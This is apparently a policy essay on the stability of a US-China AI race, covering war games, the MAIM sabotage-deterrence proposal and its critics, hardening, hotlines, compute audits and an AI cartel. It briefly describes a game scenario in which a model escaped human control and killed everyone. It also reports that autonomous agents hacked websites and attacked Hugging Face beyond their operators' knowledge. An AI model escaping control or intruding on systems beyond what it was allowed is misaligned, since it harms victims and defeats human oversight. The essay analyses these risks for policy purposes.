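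Susan Sample returned to the question in the late 1990s and found that disputes were more likely to escalate during a mutual build-up, even after allowing for other causes. She found this link in disputes before 1945 but not in the nuclear age. That is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, but major powers have fought so few wars since 1945 that the data could easily miss a real effect.

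Rivalry also makes the effect of arms races hard to measure, because hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose 20% of pairs of states are bitter rivals, with an 80% chance of an arms race and a 30% chance of war. The rest have a 10% chance of an arms race and a 2% chance of war. Suppose also that arms races have no effect on the chance of war. About 21% of the pairs that race would still go to war, compared with about 3.5% of those that don't. A researcher who left out rivalry would conclude that racing made war about six times as likely.

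Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to deal with this in 2005 by studying only states that already saw each other as rivals. They still found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely. This is better evidence than Wallace's, but some rivalries are more bitter than others, and governments may arm because they expect a war.

An arms race between rivals seems to be a warning sign and probably adds some danger of its own, though how much is unknown. These studies also measure arms races mainly by military spending, which would leave out much of an AI build-up because it is commercial investment.

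### Games about an AI race

War games are the only evidence in which people make decisions about AGI itself. One of the best known is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies, choose what to invest in and respond to one another's moves. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game in Paris, whose 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

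The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The teams kept investing in more capable AI and spent nothing on safety research in the turn when human-level systems came within reach. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone with nanotechnology. This disaster did not result from a first strike by either country.

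The rules made much of this likely. The nonprofit that runs the game believes that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and TIME notes that it built both assumptions into the rules. The moderator also decided how much the chip ban raised the risk of an invasion. But the players themselves chose to impose the ban and neglect safety, so those choices are the more interesting result.

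Facilitators who oversaw 43 Intelligence Rising games over four years have since looked for patterns across them. They found that races were destabilising and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Players also often negotiated international agreements, so the Paris game was not entirely typical, but the agreements were hard to keep. These findings rest mostly on the facilitators' own experience. They watched the games closely, but they also helped to run them, and the patterns come from a game with the same built-in assumptions.

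RAND's games begin with a crisis, and participants consider how the American government should respond. They act as the principals committee of the National Security Council, which brings together the president's most senior security officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one such game. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

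Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that could help American AI but undermine strategic and crisis stability with China. Players who were more worried about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. This fits Mueller's argument that stability depends largely on what decision-makers believe about AGI. However, the players already held these beliefs before the game, so other differences between them could explain some of their advice.

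Nobody played China in these games, so they can show what worried Americans might recommend, but not how Chinese leaders would react or whether the two sides would drive each other towards war. RAND's other published games are less relevant to a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents. Such analysis would also help to trace an attack on an AI programme.

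By late 2025 RAND had run 52 games across nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the project's researchers. Each game lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to about 13 players a game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the later total number of games in the hundreds.

The American government has also run exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials met in the White House Situation Room starting in 2022 to plan for AGI, and ran exercises that pitted the United States against China. The details are classified, and he would not say how the exercises ended.

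### Why a game can't give a probability

A game can show that a sequence of events is possible and that sensible people might choose each step. It can also expose a problem nobody planned for, such as a company asking the government for help in the middle of a crisis. Girven says RAND's aim is preparedness, not prediction.

Estimating the odds of real events from game outcomes is much harder. If a moderator rolls dice that give China a 30% chance of invading Taiwan after a complete chip ban, then over hundreds of games about 30% of the bans will lead to an invasion, but that only reproduces the number the moderator chose. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble, and a two-hour game can't reproduce months of pressure from allies, generals and voters.

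Even a perfectly realistic game gives weak evidence if it is run only a few times. If six runs all ended without an attack, the true chance of an attack could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 43 such runs, that limit would fall to about 7%, but only if the runs were independent and the players resembled real leaders.

### How far do the nuclear cases carry over?

None of the attacked programmes belonged to a major nuclear power. Iraq's missile strike on Dimona is the only attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey, and Iraq was already at war at the time. The Soviet Union in 1969 and some American officials in the 1950s considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals, but neither government did. This is what we would expect if nuclear deterrence works, but there are too few cases to tell how reliable it is.

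Physical differences should also make an attack on AI less attractive. Iraq's Osirak reactor was a single building, whereas a large AI industry is spread across many data centres, more like Iran's nuclear programme, which partly survived attack. An attacker would also have to avoid starting a nuclear war, which neither Iraq nor Iran could threaten.

A few months' delay, however, could be worth far more in an AI race than it was in Iran. Setting Iran's nuclear programme back by three to nine months did not resolve the dispute, and another war followed eight months later. In an AI race, at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month halt would let a rival that kept going pull ahead by a factor of about three. An attack that would be a poor way to stop a nuclear programme might therefore look worthwhile to a government that needed only enough time to take the lead.

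## Would threats of sabotage keep the race stable?

A leading state might be more cautious if it thought its AI programme could be attacked. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose relying on that caution, an approach they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and states that know this to be less willing to make one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

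### How the threat would work

MAIM is based on rivals' fear of each other's superintelligence projects. If an American company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the United States could use it to dominate China. If the company lost control, the AI might threaten everybody, including American allies. China would have a reason to stop the project in either case. The same argument applies if China takes the lead, and *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, considers how the United States might respond.

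In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break down the argument that threats of sabotage would keep the race stable. Its premises are that superintelligence brings world domination, that China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and that the United States would rather slow down than fight that war. The conclusion is that both countries settle for restrained development.

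The threatened sabotage also has to be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to MAIM's critics and argue that AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive.

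The clearest trigger for sabotage would be AI systems carrying out AI research without people. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, calls this an "intelligence recursion". The possible responses escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with a mild response gives its rival a chance to back down and finds out whether stronger action is needed.

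To limit escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines, explain which projects would provoke which responses and connect sabotage to specific security interests. They also want states to avoid drastically hardening their AI sites and to accept some verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They present MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

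IAPS separates the prediction in MAIM from the recommendation. The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the two countries advance slowly together under that threat. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation unwise.

### Keeping a first strike available

MAIM is meant to improve arms race stability by keeping AI programmes vulnerable to a first strike. Cold War arms control, by contrast, was meant to make first strikes pointless, which is why Schelling welcomed even Soviet missile submarines. One defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a project merely for trying to build a large underground data centre, which would make a protective measure a reason to attack.

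The threat of sabotage discourages a bid for dominance only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. Suppose a bid costs 20, has a 60% chance of success without sabotage and would be worth 100. Its expected profit is 40. If rivals can stop it with probability *q*, the expected profit becomes 60(1 − *q*) − 20, which is negative once *q* exceeds 67%. A larger prize makes rivals more willing to attack, but it also makes the leader more willing to risk an attack. If dominance is worth 300, *q* has to exceed 89% to make the bid unprofitable.

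In this example, only the prospect of wasting 20 deters the leader. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar objection in an early response to the proposal. They argued that a state loses roughly as much by halting its programme as it would if a rival destroyed the programme, so it may as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at a recursion could steer that state towards less dangerous methods, and protecting its sites would divert resources from research. Their first point is a good reply to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, because a state that gives up only full automation can keep the rest of its AI industry. But this bargain is much narrower than a general restraint on AI.

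They add that a state which hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". This is less convincing, since a state might harden its sites because its rivals keep threatening to sabotage them.

### What a threat needs in order to work

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI is a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The table applies the conditions to nuclear retaliation and to AI sabotage, using doubts raised by Abecassis and by Wildeford and Delaney.

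| Condition | Threat of nuclear retaliation | Threat of AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Met, because the attack itself is the line | Doubtful, because general progress in programming also helps to automate AI research |
| Others can see a violation | Mostly met | Poorly met |
| Governments can say clearly where the line is | Met | Met for full automation, but not for the stages before it |
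| The threatening state has the means | Met | Met for delay, doubtful for a complete stop |
| The threatening state has the will | Mostly met | More believable for covert interference than for missile strikes |
| The harm outweighs the gain | Met | Doubtful if the gain is world dominance |
| The target weighs costs and risks | Mostly met | Uncertain, because fear of losing could encourage gambling |

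Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the requirements of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney had argued, for example, that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a leader who expects sabotage can be deterred without knowing which rival will carry it out. That is a fair answer before an attack, but after one, a victim that guesses wrong might retaliate against an innocent country.

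### Would a government carry it out?

Mazarr repeats the RAND critics' main objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that either would start a war based on the available intelligence. A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it, so a state could escape the threat by winning the race quickly.

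Wildeford and Delaney think threats of retaliation could deter sabotage. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If they attacked, they would also look like the aggressors, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business.

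Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. They also expect attitudes to change as governments learn what superintelligence could do, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a rival's coercive bid for total dominance.

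Their reply is persuasive for covert interference, which a government can attempt without first winning over the public, but less so for attacks large enough to stop a programme. In the earlier *p* × *s* × *L* test with *L* at 100, an attack that loses the attacker 5 is worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of averting the loss of 100, whereas one that loses the attacker 60 needs a 60% chance. Threats of small attacks are therefore easier to believe, but those attacks do less damage to the programme. MAIM's ladder is meant to solve this problem, since a government that has carried out a small attack looks more likely to carry out a larger one. But a small attack also warns the target and gives it time to protect itself.

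### Would sabotage stop the work?

Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined developer to recover from sabotage. It could rebuild damaged data centres, move training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Abecassis adds that developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. He compares such sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and AI hardware is more varied and has many different operators.

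Abecassis has also seen both sides use covert sabotage in tabletop exercises about an AI race. Their programmes slowed but continued, and he had not yet seen a game in which sabotage or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the results depended on the rules of the games.

Mutual sabotage of this kind would slow the race without changing who is ahead. If both programmes lose a third of their speed, their doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 5.4 months, and the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. Researchers would have more time to work on safety, but both governments would still be racing and would also be attacking each other.

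Supporters of MAIM can answer that sabotage could make a bid for dominance unattractive without destroying the project. The commenter who proposed threatening underground data centres also counts stealing a model as a possible form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But theft wouldn't reduce the danger of losing control of the AI, and might double it by giving a second state the same system.

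Abecassis distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which makes the state pursuing it regret the project even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial at the bottom of its escalation ladder. If sabotage can only delay a project that promises world dominance, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which means threatening targets outside the AI sector. Such threats are less credible between nuclear powers, and carrying them out is more likely to start a war.

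### Where is the red line?

A fleet of AI systems doing all of a company's research without people would be a fairly clear violation. Abecassis accepts this example but thinks the line is too close to the danger. Once a developer crosses it, rivals may have very little time to notice, decide and act.

Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that gets better at programming can also do more AI research, even if its developer never aimed for that. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

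A rival can also advance through many small steps, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Suppose a rival could reach dominance in ten steps, each adding 4 to the loss that sabotage could prevent, and sabotage would itself mean a loss of 20 for the attacker. No single step justifies an attack, although together they add up to 40. A government that judges each step separately will never attack, while one that looks ahead might attack after the first step, when the rival has done almost nothing. MAIM is meant to avoid both outcomes.

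Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can work without being precise. American officials have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals haven't tested where that threshold lies. Laws also use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks. If the talks failed, an early act of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far.

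They are right that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. But a country can easily refrain from attacking a power grid, whereas AI companies are always automating a little more of their work for commercial reasons, so a rival has to keep stopping short of a line whose position it doesn't know. Even METR couldn't be sure whether Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. Sabotage would also do little to clarify the rules for a target that thought it was obeying them.

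Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Governments could then act long before a recursion, but they would have to give up or delay many other benefits of AI. They would also have to accept far more restraint than MAIM requires, because the rule would forbid work that both governments currently want their companies to do.

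### Retaliation compared with readiness to attack

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because it would make readiness to attack first a permanent policy. Nuclear peace depended on a secure second strike, which made attacking first futile. Both superpowers sometimes looked for ways around this, but their leaders recognised that a large nuclear attack would be senseless.

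Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the description. They write that MAIM is based on preemption and compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, though in the terms used earlier, most of the sabotage under MAIM would be preventive. They consider the comparison with MAD a teaching aid and say that the case for MAIM depends on the particular features of AI.

A state that threatens nuclear retaliation has to act only if it is attacked, but a state that threatens to sabotage a recursion has to act when it believes one has started, even if its rival has no plan to attack anybody. Crisis stability then depends on whether that belief is correct. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

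Suppose a rival starts a recursion in 5% of years, and that a recursion always produces a decisive advantage unless somebody stops it. An intelligence agency detects 80% of recursions but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without a recursion. After an alarm, the chance that a recursion is under way is only about 30%. If sabotage works half the time and the loss from a rival's decisive advantage is 100, attacking after an alarm has an expected benefit of 15.

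A government that expects to lose 20 by sabotaging a rival will wait. But if governments have come to accept sabotage as self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, the expected loss might fall to 10. The government then attacks after every alarm, and about 70% of its attacks hit a rival that has done nothing wrong. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is above 60%.

Better monitoring would help considerably. If it cut false alarms to 2% of innocent years, about 68% of alarms would be correct. MAIM is therefore much more dangerous if governments adopt its threats before its verification measures.

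Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Even without MAIM, poor information and sudden breakthroughs will tempt states to attack if they are rational and don't cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' models. They think MAIM brings some order to these temptations through agreed warnings, talks and gradual steps.

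They have a point about the source of the danger, and talks about red lines could help whether or not anybody calls them MAIM. But their defence doesn't cover the parts of the proposal that would increase the temptation to attack. Keeping AI sites exposed raises the chance that an attack will work, and making sabotage more acceptable reduces the consequences for the attacker. Governments could use the talks and inspections without doing either. Mazarr would pair restraint with resilience, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

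### Sudden, gradual and hidden progress

MAIM is least useful in a sudden takeoff. If intelligence agencies need a month to confirm that a recursion has started, and leaders need another month to decide and act, they would have time to interrupt a six-month recursion but not a three-week one. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise argues that the logic of MAD fails if the first state wins outright, because each side then rushes to deploy an unsafe system, as in Tan's model.

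Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. But a government that waited for unmistakable evidence could miss most of the time it had to act. In the earlier example of a self-reinforcing loop, the first five of the 15 doublings took about 15 months and the last five took less than four months.

A gradual takeoff gives governments more time but also makes sabotage harder to justify. If Mazarr is right about the many small steps, no single step would clearly justify an attack. Waiting would also be less risky, because a state that fell behind could still catch up. Salami slicing would remain a problem for MAIM, although it would matter less if the steps never added up to a decisive advantage.

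Poor visibility into rival projects is dangerous whether takeoff is fast or slow. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on governments being able to observe rival projects, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Hidden or scattered computing would make observation even harder.

Under MAIM, a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections. It could threaten other targets until its rival agreed to inspections, but then it would be starting with the more dangerous kind of threat. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful. They answer that rough intelligence would be enough to start with, and that fear of sabotage would give both sides a reason to accept better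 monitoring.

MAIM would probably work best if a recursion took many months, needed a few large data centres and left evidence that rivals could clearly see. At the end of 2026, the best systems still depend on large computing sites, so AI development partly fits this description. But automation is much harder to see, and two governments that wanted to escape the threat could also make their computing less visible.

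### Have governments accepted the idea?

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking in MAIM's terms, since American leaders expect to stay ahead and most Chinese experts don't foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, urges policymakers on a campaign page to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into action, but the page isn't evidence that any government has done so.

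American politics would make it hard for the United States to accept MAIM openly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that slowing down in response to a Chinese threat could look like giving in to blackmail, and would mean giving up the chance to use an AI lead to spread liberal democracy. The official American goal of winning the race also fits poorly with a bargain in which neither side may pull decisively ahead. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hides and hardens its AI programme and promises massive retaliation for any attack on it. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

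Governments may be secretly preparing to sabotage each other's AI projects, as their intelligence and cyber agencies do with other technologies. These preparations would let a government attack, but a rival that didn't know about them would have no reason to slow down.

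## Which measures reduce one danger without raising the other?

Supporters of MAIM want to restrain the race by keeping AI programmes vulnerable to attack. Most other proposals try to discourage attacks. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts them into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Protection keeps an attack from succeeding, threats worsen its consequences for the attacker, and reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller focuses on averting attacks and says less about the build-up, but a measure that discourages an attack can still encourage a rival to race.

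### Denying an attack success

A state can protect its AI programme by intercepting attacks, hiding its sites, hardening them, and keeping enough spare capacity to rebuild. Mueller notes that hardening varies with the target. A data centre needs protection from missiles, software from hackers, and an engineer from assassins and bribes. These defences are more reliable than a threat or a promise because they work whatever either government says later. But the state has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can target whatever remains exposed, such as the single power line supplying a hardened data centre.

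Defences also discourage an attack only if the attacker stands to lose a lot by attacking. In the earlier test for a fast takeoff, an attack with expected losses of 60 needed a 75% chance of success. A cyberattack with expected losses of 1 would need only a 1.25% chance, and few defenders could hold a powerful state's hackers to a lower chance than that. Defences are therefore more likely to discourage a missile attack than a cyberattack.

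Two RAND proposals rely mainly on protection. One, Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy (April 2026), would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and keep as many options open as possible.

Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. It combines pledges of restraint, better intelligence about rivals, continued investment in AI, and resilience, which he considers the most important part. Besides dispersing and defending AI sites, he proposes improving cybersecurity across the country, training the public, and preparing essential services to keep running when damaged. The victim of an attack could then retaliate in many ways, which is his equivalent of a secure second strike.

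Mazarr's investment goal is to avoid falling decisively behind, which two countries can both achieve. American officials have set the more demanding goal of leading, which only one country can achieve. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

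American policy also conflicts with dispersal. Mueller's protective measures include spreading capacity among allies, but President Trump said the same week that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

Mueller warns that the "preempt" half of his first approach, attacking a rival's forces before it can use them, could trigger a major war. Such an attack would also confirm the rival's reasons for arming.

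### How hardening can speed up the race

Suppose A leads, and B thinks A has an 80% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, in which case B would lose 100. B can attack A's data centres, which adds an expected loss of 20. It can also start a crash programme, which adds a loss of 15 and cuts A's chance to 60%. A then hardens its sites, which lowers an attack's chance of success from 50% to 20%. The table gives B's expected losses.

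| B's choice | Before A hardens its sites | After A hardens its sites |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Attack | 60 | 84 |
| Crash programme | 75 | 75 |
| Both | 65 | 83 |

Before the hardening, B's best choice is to attack. Adding a crash programme would not be worth its cost of 15, because the attack has already halved the danger and the programme would save only another 10. After the hardening, an attack is worse for B than doing nothing, but the crash programme now saves 20, so A has made itself safer and also led B to race harder.

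This switch happens only if B was seriously considering an attack. If B would lose 60 by attacking, as it might against a nuclear power, it prefers the crash programme before and after the hardening. Hardening against missile strikes may therefore do little to speed up a race between the United States and China. Hardening against covert sabotage could speed it up more, because an attacker seems likely to lose less by sabotage than by a missile strike.

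Hardening also gives the leader more reason to bid for dominance. In the previous section's example, the expected gain from a bid rises from 10 to 28 if rivals' chance of stopping it falls from 50% to 20%. But a well-protected leader no longer has to finish before somebody attacks. Security measures slow research too. If they reduce A's speed by 10%, A falls 1.2 months behind schedule in a year, a large part of a four-month lead.

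A better remedy is to reduce what B would lose by coming second. If B's infrastructure, government and nuclear forces could withstand a much more capable rival, that loss might fall from 100 to 40. Even if the sites it might attack were unhardened, B's expected loss would be 32 from doing nothing, 36 from attacking and 39 from a crash programme, so B would do best to wait. Protecting a country against its rival's AI can reduce both dangers, while protecting only its own AI programme may reduce one danger and raise the other.

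AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium both include this wider kind of protection. But some ways of countering a rival's weapons resemble missile defence, which can make a first strike more attractive. Better-hidden submarines and backup power stations carry much less of that risk.

Both strategies would work best in a slow, uneven takeoff. Mazarr explicitly assumes one, though he thinks resilience would also soften the effects of a sudden crisis. Utilities and armed forces need years to replace equipment, so if one side's AI suddenly became much more capable, the other side would have only the protection it had already built.

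### Threatening retaliation

Mueller thinks threatening retaliation might be cheaper than protecting every part of the AI industry, because the United States already pays for armed forces that could fight China. He expects both countries' nuclear and conventional forces to discourage large attacks. But a threat to answer an attack below some threshold with nuclear weapons would not be believable, and neither side can be sure where that threshold is.

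Governments can make smaller threats more believable by stating them publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing, or by saying exactly which act would bring which response. But if the line is precise, a rival also learns how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and Mueller points out that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. He also mentions placing AI sites near civilian populations so that an attack looks more likely to escalate, but this would use those civilians as hostages.

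Covert attacks are harder to deter because the victim may not identify the attacker. Suppose retaliation would do the attacker 60 units of harm, and the victim has a 30% chance of identifying the attacker and, if it does, a 50% chance of retaliating. The attacker's expected loss is only 9 units, so it would still benefit from an attack that gains it 15. If better forensic work raises the chance of identification to 70%, the expected loss rises to 21, which is more than the attacker would gain.

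A state can make this threat with its existing forces without adding to the arms race. Buying new missiles for retaliation does add to it, because the buyer could also use them to strike first. Like hardening, a threat of retaliation takes away the laggard's option to attack and leaves it with a reason to accelerate.

The threat is least effective in a fast takeoff, when a laggard may think that losing the race would be as bad as any punishment. It would also be less effective if the laggard expected the leader to soon be able to ignore its retaliation anyway.

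### Pledges, hotlines and advance notice

Mueller's third approach is to make the status quo more attractive than an attack. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. A country that races hard will struggle to look harmless, but slowing down may not change its rival's mind much.

Mazarr would begin with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. There is a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan, two hostile nuclear states, not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every year. A similar pledge on AI would make an attack more embarrassing and would establish that sabotage counts as an attack, but it would do little to stop a government that thought its survival was at stake. Mazarr accepts that promises alone can't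 overcome the lack of trust and presents them as a base for further measures.

By itself, a pledge to leave a rival's AI programme alone has almost no effect on the build-up. It also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat to sabotage that programme.

Hotlines address the fear that an accident is the start of an attack. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

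In the earlier warning example, a phone call could persuade the state not to strike first. After an alarm, the state put the chance of an attack at 69%, above the 57% at which striking first became the better choice. Suppose it calls its rival for an explanation. An innocent rival can give a convincing one nine times in ten, while a guilty rival can bluff successfully three times in ten. A convincing answer lowers the estimate to 43%, so the state waits. If a guilty rival could bluff as often as an innocent one could explain, the answer would not change the estimate. Officials therefore need evidence the other side can check, such as computer logs.

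They also need to know what happened. An unconvincing answer raises the estimate to 94%, and an innocent government might give one because it did not know what a private company's agents were doing. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but the company did not find out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. A week is a long delay in a military crisis, so a useful channel would need company engineers on call as well as diplomats.

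Hotlines carry little risk for arms race stability, since neither side has to reveal how advanced its AI is. They can help with an ambiguous intrusion that unfolds over days, but they are too slow for automated weapons that respond to each other in milliseconds.

Governments could announce any AI training run above a certain size in advance, giving its starting date, expected length and general purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, promising each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. With notice of training runs, a rival that saw a sudden increase in power use would know the reason, and an unannounced run would be clear evidence of a violation.

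The notice could also create a deadline. If China learned that a decisive American run would start in March and finish in September, it would know how long it had left to interfere. Early notice of many routine runs would reduce this danger. It could either slow or speed up the build-up, because a rival might relax if it learned that a run was modest, or copy a run that was larger than it expected.

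Notice of training runs would have revealed Anthropic's unreleased models, but perhaps not the company's acceleration, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in computing. It would give no warning of a sudden takeoff that came from a new method and required no large run.

### Can inspectors count computing power?

A limit on AI training needs a way to check that nobody has exceeded it. One possibility is to audit the supply of advanced chips. Manufacturers would report how many they make, owners would register where the chips go, and inspectors would compare the two totals. Inspectors would also visit a sample of registered sites to check that the chips are there and are being used as their owners claim.

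Small errors in counting a country's chips would not matter much at first. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 12 months on all of the country's chips. If the country hid 2% of them, the same run would take 50 years on the hidden chips. But if researchers halved the computing needed each year, a run started five years later would take only about 19 months. An error rate that was acceptable when inspections began could therefore become too high, even if it stayed the same.

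Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, as AsiaOne reported. A useful account would have to include both these rentals and smuggled chips. The leaders met in Shenzhen that month amid a scandal over the alleged smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips.

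Verified limits would reduce the fear that a rival was secretly pulling ahead, so they would help with both dangers. Verifying them would involve the trade-off between transparency and security described earlier, though remote checks would reveal less than repeated visits. Counting computing resources works best in a slow takeoff in which large amounts of them remain essential.

### An AI cartel

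Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think that states will not accept the inspections needed to limit AI itself. They propose making military AI easier to recognise instead. The leading states and companies would form a cartel that requires military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive chips or use networks cut off from civilian ones. Members would audit each other and make compliance a condition of receiving military AI technology or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe use the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which requires safeguards on civilian nuclear exports, as a model.

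Vaynman and Volpe prefer a cartel to rules set by one dominant country. They think China's progress under American chip restrictions has already ruled out the second option. A deal between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out the European Union and the companies, which may matter as much as governments. A cartel could offer companies higher prices from government customers, access to profitable markets and public money to help them comply. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some arrangements of this kind could protect the leading companies from competition.

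The cartel would mainly help arms race stability. A government that could recognise its rival's military AI would have less reason to assume that every commercial data centre was part of a hidden arsenal. It could also negotiate limits on particular weapons. But the cartel wouldn't limit how much military AI anyone built, and a government that could see its rival's large programme might decide to match it.

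Separate military hardware would let an attacker spare the civilian economy, so a strike might be less likely to grow into a general war. But the separation would also give the attacker a clearer target and could make a limited strike look acceptable.

Another difficulty is that, by Vaynman and Volpe's own account, AI could convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months. A country could then keep its labelled military systems small and rely on converting civilian ones during a crisis. The most frightening model might be a company's unreleased research system, which would carry no military label.

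They also assume that leads between major powers will be short and uncertain. If one state gained a large lead within weeks, the cartel would have little time to agree on a watermark, and the leader would have little reason to stay in the cartel.

### Making second place tolerable

Sharing the benefits of AI reduces the gap between winning and losing. Mueller's examples range from technology exchange between American and Chinese firms to joint development. He adds that even a group of countries that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would restrain Washington.

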